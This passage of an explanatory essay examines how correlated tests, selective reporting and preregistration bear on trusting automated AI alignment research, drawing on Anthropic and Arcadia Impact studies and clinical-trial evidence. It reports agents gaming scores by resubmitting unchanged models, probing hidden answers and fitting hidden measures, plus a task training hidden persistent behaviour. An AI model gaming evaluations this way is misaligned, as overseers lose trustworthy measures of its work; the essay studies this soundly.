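0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2008.

The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.2008, or about 5, and the risk falls only to about 5%. That is roughly 200 times the risk calculated by treating the tests as independent.

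| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Likelihood ratio from ten passes | Remaining risk, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 91 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% | 5 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 2 | 11% |

If *q* is the chance that the assumption is false, the ratio cannot exceed 1/*q*, however many tests the system passes. Ninety more passes would raise the ratio from 4.98 to 5.00. One pass on a test that doesn't need the assumption, also with a ratio of two to one, would double the overall ratio to about 10 and halve the risk to 2.4%. Agents can easily produce the ninety extra tests, so the amount of research is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is.

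People may respond by trusting AI-generated research less. That would help, but discounting each paper by a fixed amount isn't enough. Someone who treated each pass as worth 1.17 to one, instead of two to one, would get about the right answer for ten tests, but the same discount would give odds of millions to one for a hundred tests. Heavy discounting would also mean that people learned little from sound research.

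The calculation is easy given *q*, but the 20% used here is made up, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure the real figure. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, such as Bayesian belief networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but these networks can include only the connections that someone has thought of.

### How selection makes this worse

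Correlation between tests can mislead a reader who has seen every result. Selective reporting is a separate problem that can mislead even when the tests are independent, as with the three fertiliser trials picked from sixty. If an agent runs twenty independent tests and reports only ten that passed, the likelihood ratio is only 1.7, because a dangerous system would pass at least ten 59% of the time. The table combines this selection with the shared assumption, which again has a 20% chance of being false.

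| Tests run, with ten passes reported | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with the shared assumption | Remaining risk with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.0 | 4.8% |
| 12 | 52 | 4.6 | 5.1% |
| 15 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 7.4% |
| 20 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 14% |

A complete run log would expose this kind of selection. In this example, a single failed test would prove the system dangerous, because a safe system always passes. The log would not solve the problem of the shared assumption, since all the passes in it could be real.

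Selection can also happen before anyone runs a test. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Steering involves deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. A reviewer can check the experiments that agents ran, but judging the steering also requires considering the ones they didn't run, and there is no agreed measure of success. If agents drift towards the kinds of test that systems tend to pass, this selection will correlate the results by giving them a shared bias, as happened when drug companies funded researchers whose methods already suited the companies.

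An agent could pick the most important papers for people to study closely. Fewer papers are easier to combine, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. If an agent picks ten papers out of a thousand, people could confirm all ten without learning whether the other 990 contradict them.

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing an alternative, in which an agent writes a few new papers to capture what the whole collection shows. A second agent reads only these and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the accuracy of its predictions becomes the score. This would discourage the first agent from leaving out unwelcome findings, but it would not help with research that nobody had done.

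### The weak-to-strong study

Two Anthropic studies show how agents behave when alignment research has a numerical score. In the first, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

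PGR = (trained model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score here is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days on a dataset about which chatbot replies people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.97. The human baseline was 0.23, the best result two of the researchers got after spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. This compares new methods designed for the task with existing ones, so it doesn't show how well people would have done if they had also invented methods and tested them as often.

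The report gives the total length of the agents' search, 800 hours, but not the number of methods they tried. The agents could submit unlimited answers and received a score for each. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test data into validation data. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, states that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task.

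The difference between 0.97 and 0.23 is probably too large to be luck, but these scores don't show whether the methods work on other data. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to mathematics and programming data, adjusting only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on programming. If they had tested only on mathematics, both methods would have seemed to work generally.

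The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The best configuration improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this method the agents' "most effective method", but according to the full report it had scored 0.78, and another method had scored 0.97. The mistake makes the agents' work look worse, because a reader would think their best method had failed in production when nobody had reported trying it there. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out the stronger model's knowledge well enough, but they also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of a particular dataset or model.

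### The study of ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described a broader experiment. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the problem out of a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training time. On each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers calculated

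share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues report the following results for the best method in each search.

| Alignment failure | Methods proposed | Gap closed by the best |
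|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's beliefs) | 221 | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Hallucination (claims the source doesn't support) | 200 | 40% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% |
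| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 44 | 96% |

These percentages are somewhat too high because each is the best of many noisy scores, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. To estimate roughly how much luck could contribute, suppose there are four benchmarks with 200 questions each, and a method raises the model's score from 50% to 75% on all of them. The share of the gap closed then has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The best of 150 equally good methods would score about 2.6 standard errors too high, or 8 points. The real excess is probably smaller, since many of the methods were clearly worse than the best. An error of that size would hardly change the result for deception, but it would matter for sycophancy.

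The researchers were more careful with their later tests. They kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents, and the method with the highest search score beat the untrained model on all ten. For each failure, they then picked the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and tested it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also tested it with Petri, a program in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge grades the response. The gains persisted on the larger models, and the Petri scores improved for almost every failure. Because the researchers had not used Petri to choose these methods, the Petri results are better evidence than the percentages in the table.

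A follow-up suggests that the last part of each search did little to make the model safer. Chen and colleagues ran Petri on four methods from the deception search, ranging from the worst to the best. On Petri's scale of 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Agents may have spent the later stages fitting the benchmarks rather than improving safety, but four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell.

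The agents sometimes resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. An AI monitor, with a second review of whatever it flagged, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and 26 of these cases were such resubmissions. One resubmission reached the top three for the alignment failure it targeted, but none became the reported method.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

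The researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents received a score after every attempt and could try again. This matters especially for the check on general abilities, because someone who saw that their idea had failed it might have fixed the problem with a small change. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed that check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison, and see it as evidence that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

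A chart in Anthropic's summary makes the difference look larger. For deception, it shows agents closing 85% of the gap and human researchers closing 20%. The 85% is the average of the agents' best methods across several runs, but the 20% is the average of all six human proposals. The summary also states that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed more than 60% of the gap. Both comparisons may be accurate, but the chart uses the weaker baseline.

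### The test on a production model

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

This result is harder to interpret than the earlier ones because the agents used Petri to guide the search, so the 65% is the best of more than 50 scores on the same measure. Anthropic describes the winning data as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure because it contains only about 2,400 examples. But Chen and colleagues caution that they treated and measured only ten failures, so the result does not directly apply to the model's overall alignment. The production procedure may also have been preventing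 problems that nobody measured.

### What objective benchmarks leave open

Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate. They accept the concern of Bowkis and colleagues about tasks where human judgement is unreliable, but point out that here a benchmark measures whether a method works, so an agent can't succeed just by writing a persuasive paper. The hidden benchmark and the monitor also make it harder to succeed by gaming the score.

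This is a good defence against some output-level failures, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues showed how much that choice matters by having agents improve a model's score on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the agents had not used, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second. The first score was correct, so checking it would not have revealed that the method had failed to make the model generally resistant to prompt injection. A larger experiment with three jailbreak benchmarks gave a similar result.

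Even several benchmarks together can reward the wrong behaviour. In a week-long run on a larger model, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The submission with the highest safety score, 48.0, had made the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers rejected it because they had expected this side effect and set a limit on it in advance, which they could not have done for side effects they had not thought of. The best acceptable submission scored 21.6.

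Their check on general abilities also missed a probable loss. In the main experiment, scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Every method passed because each fall, on its own, was small enough to be due to chance. But if training had no effect on this ability and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about 1 time in 1,024. The results weren't fully independent, because every test used the same questions, but a real decline is still the most likely explanation. Chen and colleagues say the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that abilities are unchanged.

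Some dangerous behaviours have no benchmark because they are too new or too rare, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. A developer using these results in an overall safety assessment would have to judge how much such gaps matter, which is the kind of judgement Bowkis and colleagues were worried about.

The developer would also have to decide how much the ten results support one another. The same kind of agent searched for all ten methods, and the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, served as both auditor and judge in Petri. A blind spot in that model could affect all ten results.

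Both studies provide some evidence that agents tend to converge on similar approaches. In the first, agents without assigned starting points soon settled on a few approaches. In the second, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. But the agents read one another's results, which would encourage convergence even among people. Human researchers also had ideas similar to the agents'. The best human and AI methods for deception both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it.

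### What Arcadia Impact found in its logs

People could look for these problems in the run logs, which helped an AI auditor find faults in automated machine-learning papers. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three runs at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, suggests that this is difficult even for the people who set up the research. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions full of jargon, and researchers who read them often formed biased or incorrect impressions.

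In one run, four to six Claude agents looked for ways to teach a model made-up concepts. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought all the agents had done useful work. Arcadia then used "check-ins", in which someone copies an agent's conversation partway through and asks the copy what it is trying to do. This is how the team found that one agent had started working directly on the hidden measure and another had made more than ten nearly identical submissions in the hope of a lucky score.

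A researcher's impression of a run could also be too harsh. In another run, Arcadia asked agents to gather evidence that AI safety researchers were getting their opinions from Claude, and to write a blog post arguing this. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed, because the agents had found that the AI judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. The researcher dismissed a repeat of this run as worthless too, but check-ins showed that there had been periods of real research, including one in which an agent collected data from an online forum.

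In the most successful run, agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that later training would not remove it. Their methods reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the score could not measure further improvement. The agents then designed harder tests of their own and used them to improve their methods. Arcadia's explanation is that the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise the score. The agents did much the same when Arcadia repeated the run.

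Arcadia chose these three examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common such problems are. A check-in also relies on the agent's own account, which may be false. In the blog-post task, Arcadia had fixed the conclusion in advance, and it thinks this may have encouraged the agents to game the score.

The blog-post runs are also a small example of correlated evidence. Arcadia used different Claude models for the original run and the repeat, and did not suggest what evidence to look for. Agents in both runs examined the same piece of testing software, calculated what share of its code changes Claude had written, and made that their main evidence. Someone who received the two posts separately might have taken the second as independent support for the first.

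## Preregistration, registries and complete logs as safeguards

Much of the selection described so far misleads readers because they don't know what else the researcher tried. The obvious remedy is for researchers to disclose it, either by recording their plans in advance or by keeping a log of everything they did and letting others read it. Economists worked out in the 1980s when disclosure should succeed, and medicine and psychology have since tried it on a large scale.

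### When silence counts as bad news

Suppose a bag of fertiliser is equally likely to be worth $0, $10, $20, $30 or $40 to a farmer, and the company selling it has run a trial that shows which. The company can publish the result or stay silent, but it can't lie, because farmers could check. Farmers pay what they expect a bag to be worth.

If farmers know that the trial took place, the company can't gain by staying silent. At first a silent company could charge the average, $20, so a company with a $30 or $40 product would publish in order to charge more. Farmers would then realise that silent companies have products worth $20 or less, and would pay them only $10. The company with the $20 product would therefore publish too, followed by the one with the $10 product. Only a company with a worthless product would have no reason to publish, so farmers would assume that a silent company's product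 is worthless. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process *unravelling*.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop partway if the audience isn't sure that the sender has any evidence. Suppose half of all companies never ran a trial, and have no way to prove it. Companies with a $0 or $10 product can now hide among them, and farmers will pay a silent company

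(0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (0 + 10)/5) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/5) = 11 / 0.7 = $15.71.

| Chance that a company has run a trial | Results it hides | Price after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none worth hiding | $0 |
| 90% | $0 | $7.14 |
| 50% | $0 and $10 | $15.71 |
| 10% | $0 and $10 | $19.36 |

These farmers don't overpay on average, because they allow for hidden results. But they can't tell a poor product from an untested one, so an honest company that ran no trial loses $4.29 a bag because farmers suspect it of hiding a bad result.

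A public registry of trials moves readers from Dye's situation towards the one that Grossman and Milgrom described. Readers can learn from it that a trial exists and ask what happened to it. They can also find out that a company ran sixty trials and showed three. However, someone has to compare the registry with the publications and draw the conclusion. The policymakers in the tobacco model never asked why anyone was showing them a result, so a registry would not have helped them.

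### Heart trials before and after registration

The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for a change around that date in trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They found 55 such trials that tested drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease and cost more than $500,000 a year.

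Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been on the registry before publication.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

- **Tougher comparisons.** A new drug has more trouble beating an existing drug than a placebo, but the share of trials with a placebo barely changed (60% before and 64% after).
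- **Unpublished failures.** Publication bias can't easily explain a rise in published failures, and journals publish nearly all trials of this size anyway.
- **Fewer good drugs.** Companies were developing fewer effective heart drugs, but regulators had already approved the treatments in these trials.
- **Better ordinary care.** Patients in both groups were receiving better care, which leaves less for a new treatment to add. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could account for some of the change.

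The best evidence for registration comes from the later trials' other outcomes. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure that was not the primary outcome. If their investigators had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have appeared successful, close to the earlier 57%. The range depends on whether the twelve include the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome.

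The later trials also used surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, less often, a change the paper does not analyse. By a rough count of the outcomes it lists, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used one, compared with four of the 25 later trials. The decline in success is just as steep when these trials are excluded. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, seven of 14 succeeded before 2000 and one of 21 afterwards.

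Timing is a more serious difficulty. According to the start dates in the paper, 18 of the 25 later trials had received funding before the registry opened. Their investigators registered them before publication but could not have done so before the trials began. Registration may still have stopped the investigators from switching outcomes at the end. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline, since too much else changed around 2000.

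### Registered Reports and ordinary preregistration

A registry entry does not require a journal to publish a disappointing result. In a *Registered Report*, a format the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, reviewers assess the research question and methods before the researchers collect data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan or explain any departures.

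Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Partial support counted as support, according to *Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier version of the work.

The 96% rate of positive results is hard to believe as a record of everything psychologists tested. Even if every hypothesis had been true and every study had 80% power, only 80% of the results would have been positive. With the same power and a 5% false-positive rate, researchers would get 44% positive results if about half of their hypotheses were true.

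But the two groups of researchers may also have tested different kinds of hypothesis. The earliest Registered Reports were replications, and a researcher who doubts a published finding has good reason to choose a format that guarantees publication even if the replication fails. Scheel and colleagues consider reduced publication bias and fewer false positives a plausible but unproven cause of the difference.

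The evidence for ordinary preregistration, without the journal's promise, is weaker. A later comparison matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them Registered Reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. Results were positive in 69% of the preregistered studies and 68% of the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116.

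This comparison covered only published papers, so it could not show whether preregistration had changed what researchers left unpublished. It also counted many hypotheses per paper, while Scheel and colleagues counted one. Still, the contrast suggests that the promise to publish matters at least as much as the written plan.

### Departures from the plan

A plan also helps only if the researchers follow it or say where they didn't. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles that had compared registered and published primary outcomes. The articles covered 6,314 studies, mostly in medicine, and an estimated 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy. Many of the articles did not say whether the researchers had disclosed the changes, so some of the discrepancies may not be misleading.

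Other checks suggest that articles rarely disclose a switched outcome. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that 23 of 101 trials had switched primary outcomes, and none of the 23 articles mentioned it. The effect of the switch was clear in 16 cases, and in six of those it favoured a significant result. Almost half of the 101 trials were also registered late, which would have let investigators choose an outcome after seeing some results.

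In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tried to correct undeclared changes to trial outcomes as they were published. For six weeks in 2015, they checked every trial in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed a guideline that requires authors to report planned outcomes and declare any changes. They counted declared changes as correct reporting, but 58 of the 67 trials (87%) still broke the guideline at least once. Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new.

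The team wrote to the journal about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. These figures are a decade old, but they show that a public plan and a stated rule can exist for years without anyone enforcing either. Giving reviewers the plan may not be enough. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* mentions a later trial in which journals sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration, with no detectable benefit.

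In psychology, too, early preregistered studies often departed from their plans without disclosing it. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined all 27 preregistered studies that earned a badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none.

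Many departures from a preregistered plan improve the study, for example when an assumption behind the planned test turns out to be false. Researchers may still hide them for fear of looking unreliable, and reviewers who punish disclosure give them a reason to. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of respondents who had never preregistered worried that a departure would make their study less credible, and 17% of those who had preregistered said this had happened to them.

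Readers can also assume that a preregistration covers more than it does. In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that four laboratories had replicated their own new findings at a high rate, and they credited practices such as large samples and preregistration. The journal retracted the paper in 2024, stating among other criticisms that the authors had not preregistered the analyses behind the main claim, although they had said they did. The authors acknowledged this error but disputed other criticisms. They had preregistered the individual studies but not the plan for combining them, so a reader who checked only the individual preregistrations would have found nothing wrong.

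### Preregistering experiments that take seconds

Preregistration normally relies on the data not existing when the plan is registered. A psychologist who has to recruit 200 people can't easily run the study first and write the plan afterwards. An AI agent that experiments on other AI models can do this in minutes, so readers can't tell whether it made a prediction before or after seeing the result.

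Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, considers experiments that use AI models as participants, for instance in economic games or moral dilemmas. Researchers can vary the model, the prompt's wording, the randomness of the answers, and the rule for handling refusals. To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested for *anchoring*, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. The test covered 2,430 specifications, which were all the combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the truth, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. On a scale where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the number, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models that all showed humanlike anchoring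 and present them as a check on one another.

Vaccaro proposes a template for preregistering such work. Under it, researchers give the exact version of each model, every setting and the full text of the prompts. They commit to one main outcome, one main test and rules for excluding answers. If they plan to test several models or prompts, they list all of them and later report all of them. They also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and whether the results shaped the hypothesis.

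The economist John Horton and his co-authors argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap, fast experiments make it easier to search for a favorable result, so readers need the safeguard more. Another objection is that anyone can rerun published code. Vaccaro answers that rerunning it confirms the reported experiment but does not reveal the others, and that busy reviewers seldom look for them.

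Nobody has tested whether the template works. The anchoring experiment shows that results vary, but not that researchers who fill in the template produce more reliable ones. The template's most useful part is the disclosure of pilot work, which is also the easiest part to evade because it depends on the researcher's word. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier.

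Even without the disclosure, a preregistered rerun can expose a lucky result. Suppose an agent tries 50 prompts that have no real effect, testing each at the 5% significance level. It has a 92% chance of getting at least one significant result. If it registers a prompt that succeeded and collects new answers, that prompt has only a 5% chance of succeeding again. But if a prompt pushes one model towards the desired answer every time, the rerun will succeed too, and the preregistration will make a quirk of that model look like a confirmed prediction.

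### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to deal with such quirks. It applies to research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument, such as a study that has a model sort thousands of texts into categories. The researcher

1. develops the procedure on current models;
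2. preregisters it in full, along with a rule for which future models qualify;
3. waits for the first qualifying model to come out;
4. runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result.

An agent or researcher can't tune a prompt to an unreleased model. The median wait for a new release is about ten days, judging by releases from four large developers between August 2025 and May 2026.

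Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as AI-written or not. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the true AI-written share should be zero, and the team counted a reported share of 3% or more as a successful hack. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days. The second day was lower in calories about half the time, and the team counted a reported share of 53% or more as a hack. They ran 11 configurations that varied in wording, format and settings on 20 models.

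When a configuration hacked one model, it usually failed on the next. The protocol would have blocked 17 of 23 hacks on the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (73%). The team also preregistered its own test. Seven configurations had hacked GPT-5.4, the last model before the preregistration, and six of them failed on the first model after it. The paper discloses that GPT-5.4 was missing from the preregistered list of pilot models. With GPT-5.3, the last listed model, the count would have been five failures out of five, so the departure did not make the result look better.

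The percentages are harder to interpret than they look, because some configurations would cross the threshold anyway. The paper's full results allow a comparison.

| Task | All usable results that crossed the threshold | Hacks that also worked on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 of 197 (12%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Food diaries | 44 of 184 (24%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

On the diaries, a configuration that had worked on one model was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next, as one would expect if most of the "hacks" were luck. That is likely, because a model that guessed at random would reach the 53% threshold on 100 diaries about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues point out that a test at the 5% level would require 59%, but they chose the lower threshold to make small shifts visible. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%. On the next model, one of them fell to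 51% and the other to 53%, which still counts as a hack, but two cases are too few to show how well the protocol stops real p-hacking. On the reviews, success carried over more often than chance would suggest, so some quirks probably persist from one model to the next.

The protocol does not seem to hide real effects. When the team resampled the diaries to create a true difference, a test on the next model detected it about as often as a repeat test on the same model.

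A researcher could still defeat the protocol by privately registering many configurations and reporting only the one that worked. Four of the six models released after the team's preregistration had at least one configuration that crossed a threshold, so someone who registered all 11 configurations would often succeed. Thomas and colleagues reply that one registration service blocks near-duplicates and another makes every registration public after a delay. Those measures suit people who file a few plans a year, but an agent could file hundreds of reworded plans. A registry for agents would therefore need to be public and show how many plans each agent had filed.

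The same idea could help with the safety research described in the last section. If Agent N committed to its tests before developers trained Agent N+1, it could not choose tests that Agent N+1 was known to pass. Committing early would not help if all the tests shared a false assumption.

### Objections about theory and exploration

Some psychologists think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue that a statistical test is informative only if the statistical model closely represents the theory. A vague theory is compatible with many analyses, and writing one of them down in advance doesn't make it a better test of the theory. They also see little reason to expect preregistration to lead researchers to better theories.

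Preregistration would not have exposed the mistake in the heart-drug trials of the 1980s, which was the theory that suppressing irregular heartbeats would save lives. A company could have preregistered a trial of whether its drug suppressed irregular heartbeats, followed the plan exactly and reported a true success.

Simmons and colleagues, who designed the Beatles experiment, replied to similar criticism in 2021 by comparing preregistration to random assignment, which is very useful even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science. This is a good answer to the claim that preregistration is worthless. But they also concede that a preregistered study may be poor, which matters if reviewers treat a badge as a sign of quality. A plan does at least help critics of a weak theory, because the theory's supporters can no longer claim to have predicted a result that went against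 them.

The other common objection is that a fixed plan discourages discovery. In the survey of psychologists, 54% of those who had never preregistered worried about losing flexibility. Vaccaro replies that researchers may explore freely if they label the results as exploratory and confirm the interesting ones in a new, preregistered study. They can also register a decision rule instead of a single design, such as using harder questions if more than 90% of the pilot answers are correct.

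That reply is less helpful to people who study rare events and can't collect new data. It is usually a strong one for AI agents, because they can run a second study with little effort. But if journals or developers value confirmed predictions more than discoveries, an agent that learns from their approval may present a discovery as a confirmed prediction.

### Counting what an agent tried

A run log avoids some of these difficulties because it records exploration without restricting it. It also doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to disclose, as long as the software that runs the experiments writes the log and the agent can't edit it.

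The most useful information in a complete log is the number of analyses that were run. Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.01 in a paper. If it ran one analysis, a useless method would produce a result that good 1% of the time. If the log shows 40 independent analyses, a useless method would produce at least one result that good 33% of the time. A reader can correct for this with simple arithmetic, but needs the number of analyses, which the paper leaves out.

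The number of runs alone can overstate the risk of a lucky score, since 40 nearly identical runs are far less likely to produce one than 40 different runs. Readers also need to know what changed between runs. It would help if the software recorded each run's time, data, settings and score in a row of a table, so that a program could count the attempts and a person could read only the unusual ones.

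Someone still has to read the plans and logs, which takes time. Goldacre's team needed one to seven hours to compare each trial with its plan. At that rate, checking the 1,601 methods in Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures would take one person 1,600 to 11,200 hours. AI auditors are much faster. The one that Luo and colleagues tested judged 74.0% of projects correctly when it had logs and code, compared with 51.4% without them, but it also raised many false alarms.

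People could instead read a random sample of project logs thoroughly. If 5% of projects concealed serious selection, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. A developer could learn from this whether the problem was common, and the checks might deter it, but they would not show whether any particular paper outside the sample was sound. The method also works only if readers recognise selection in the logs, which Arcadia's researchers often failed to do even in runs they had set up themselves.

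Current agents often leave frank notes, such as Agent Laboratory's note about its invented dataset. If developers begin to train agents on log auditors' verdicts, the agents may learn to make their notes look better without improving their work. The automatic record of which code ran, and with what result, would be harder to dress up in this way than the agents' explanations.

A log also omits anything that influenced the analysis before the run started. An agent's model may have been trained on published analyses of a well-known dataset, and so may already be predisposed to choose the specification that gives a particular answer. Its log would contain one analysis, chosen before the agent opened the data, and a reader would mistake it for a fair test.

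### What a log cannot contain

Even a complete log leaves out whatever the agent never considered, such as a better baseline it didn't know about. To find what is missing, the reader needs another source, such as a specialist's advice or the analyses of many other agents. The m-value relies on such analyses.

Full disclosure can even discourage experiments. In the fertiliser example, suppose a registry shows farmers exactly which companies have run trials. An untested company can now charge $20, because nobody suspects it of hiding a bad result. A company that runs a trial must publish the result, and can then charge $0, $10, $20, $30 or $40, which is also $20 on average. If the trial costs anything, the company is better off not running it. Without the registry, it had a reason to test, because it could publish a good result and hide a bad one.

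Drug regulators refuse to approve a drug without trials, so a company can't benefit from avoiding them. An AI developer that only asks agents to publish their logs doesn't require them to run any tests. Agents that lose credit for every failed safety test in the log would have a reason to run fewer tests, or to choose those the system seems likely to pass, which would make the log look better.

Before the work begins, the developer could have someone other than the agent choose a set of required tests and baselines. Heres and colleagues made a similar suggestion for antipsychotic trials, advising companies to ask the rival manufacturer what dose of its drug to use. A rival or critic can propose comparisons that a researcher would rather avoid, but this safeguard still misses comparisons that nobody has thought of.
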